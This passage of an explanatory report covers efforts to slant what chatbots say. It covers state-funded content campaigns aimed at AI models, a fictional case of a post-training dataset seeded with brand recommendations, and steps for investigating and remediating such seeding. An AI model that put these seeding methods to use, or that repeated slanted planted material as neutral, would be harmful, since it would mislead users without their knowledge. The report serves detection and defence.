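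The newspaper identified at least 11 websites, all of which disclose their connection with Israel. Its journalists couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. The case is therefore strong evidence of intent and coordination, but not of success. The contract's wording also doesn't make clear whether the company hoped to influence training, search results or both.

An investigator who read only the latest filing from Clock Tower X (2026) would miss the evidence in the earlier contract. The latest filing, made in June 2026, covers a new agreement worth $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. It describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and lists the payments as digital advertising, with no mention of chatbots.

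Disclosure to human readers may also fail to reach a model. On the campaign's Allyvia site, an article about a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel is followed by a notice that Clock Tower X distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. Extraction software that strips footers could remove such a notice and keep the article.

A second Israeli-funded project shows how much harder it is to prove deliberate planting without an explicit statement of intent. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy publishes reports organised around the kind of questions people type into chatbots. Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the reports when answering neutral questions. But Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* cautions that this doesn't show a systematic change in their answers or prove that the institute wrote every report for AI.

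Piro, the advertising agency that created the institute, sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". In its filing with the US government, Piro doesn't state that its work for Israel is meant to influence AI models, according to The Siasat Daily's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza*. A Piro co-founder told Politico that Israel had hired the agency to put accurate, sourced information on the public record. The service makes an AI-related aim likely, but Piro may not have provided it to Israel.

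A stated aim doesn't make the content false or the conduct improper. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* reports that US political candidates now write material with chatbots in mind too. The lack of a filed contract doesn't clear anyone either, because a covert operator has good reason not to file one.

### Investigating slanted rows on a model hub

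The procedure below is inferred from the four claims and doesn't describe a real investigation. It uses the fictional home-repair dataset, in which 40 of 20,000 answers recommend Tarnwick's heat pumps.

When a post-training dataset is slanted, an investigator has to find out whether somebody chose the slant and whether the uploader knew about it. The intended audience is clear, because people upload such files for training models. With a propaganda website, by contrast, the slant is usually obvious and the dispute is about the intended audience.

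1. **Save a copy.** The owner can delete the dataset or rewrite its history, so the investigator first stores the files and records their fingerprints.
2. **Read the commit history.** This is the log of changes to the files, with the account and time for each. Forty Tarnwick answers that arrived together under the description "fixed typos" would be suspicious. If they were there from the start, the log reveals much less.
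3. **Look for an earlier source.** The same answers may appear in an older dataset, in which case the uploader may have copied them without noticing. The investigation then moves to whoever wrote them.
4. **Check linked accounts.** The investigator looks for accounts that share contact details, files or unusual phrases. Such links matter more if the accounts pretend to be unconnected.
5. **Look for a sponsor.** Payment from Tarnwick or its advertising agency would be strong evidence, especially if the contract mentioned the recommendations. A sponsor that paid for general home-repair advice might know nothing about them.
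6. **Compare the dataset card with the files.** A card that promises "neutral advice from independent plumbers" would be misleading if one marketing employee wrote all forty answers. Mere silence is weak evidence, since many cards contain almost nothing.
7. **Search for re-uploads.** If the hub removes the dataset and the same rows return under another name, the investigator should check whether the new uploader knew about the removal. Hobbyists often re-post files that have disappeared.

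A pattern across unrelated datasets would be more convincing than any one of these clues. If linked accounts also published gardening and mortgage datasets, each with a few dozen answers recommending Tarnwick, coincidence would be hard to believe.

### Why removal is not a recall

A hub can delete a seeded dataset or label it with a warning. Either step protects people who haven't downloaded it yet, but copies remain on other people's computers and in datasets that include its rows. Deleted web pages likewise remain in earlier crawls that captured them.

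Deletion doesn't affect trained models either, because their weights have already changed. Any slant remains in them and in the derivatives and student models that picked it up.

A recall would have to notify everyone who used the material. Lineage records can identify some later datasets, but because people can download a file for private use, the hub has no list of the models trained on it. A useful notice would include the affected rows and describe the slant, so that developers could search for reworded copies and test their models. If the evidence of intent is still disputed, the notice can describe the slant without accusing the uploader.

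A developer's next step depends on where the slant entered. If it came from pages supplied by a search tool, the developer can block those pages immediately, although that may not be enough. In a small trial by the Global Disinformation Index, blocking 191 sites reduced the number of Claude's answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 with one setting and 13 with the other), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims.

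Slanted material in the training data does not always require a full retrain, which DFRLab describes as very expensive and the only fix. A developer who finds the slant in a post-training dataset can return to the base model and repeat only the later stages. Further training can also weaken a slant, as it did with the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' work, or change a model's political answers, as Perplexity's did with DeepSeek-R1. But only retraining without the material is certain to remove its influence, and models that other people have derived from the original would still need the same treatment.

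Signed provenance records would make later investigations easier. The publisher computes a fingerprint of the dataset and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed. If the record also lists the fingerprints of the source datasets, a developer can quickly check whether a seeded file is among them. But a signature can't show that the answers are fair, and a seeder can sign a file too.

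The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Providers use the European Commission's template to list the main public datasets and, for most companies, the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

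Such a summary could show that a developer used Common Crawl or scraped a large state news site. It doesn't list individual pages or rows, so a small blog or a 20,000-row dataset could easily go unnamed. Someone who has found the Tarnwick answers would still have to ask the developer whether that file was in the training data.
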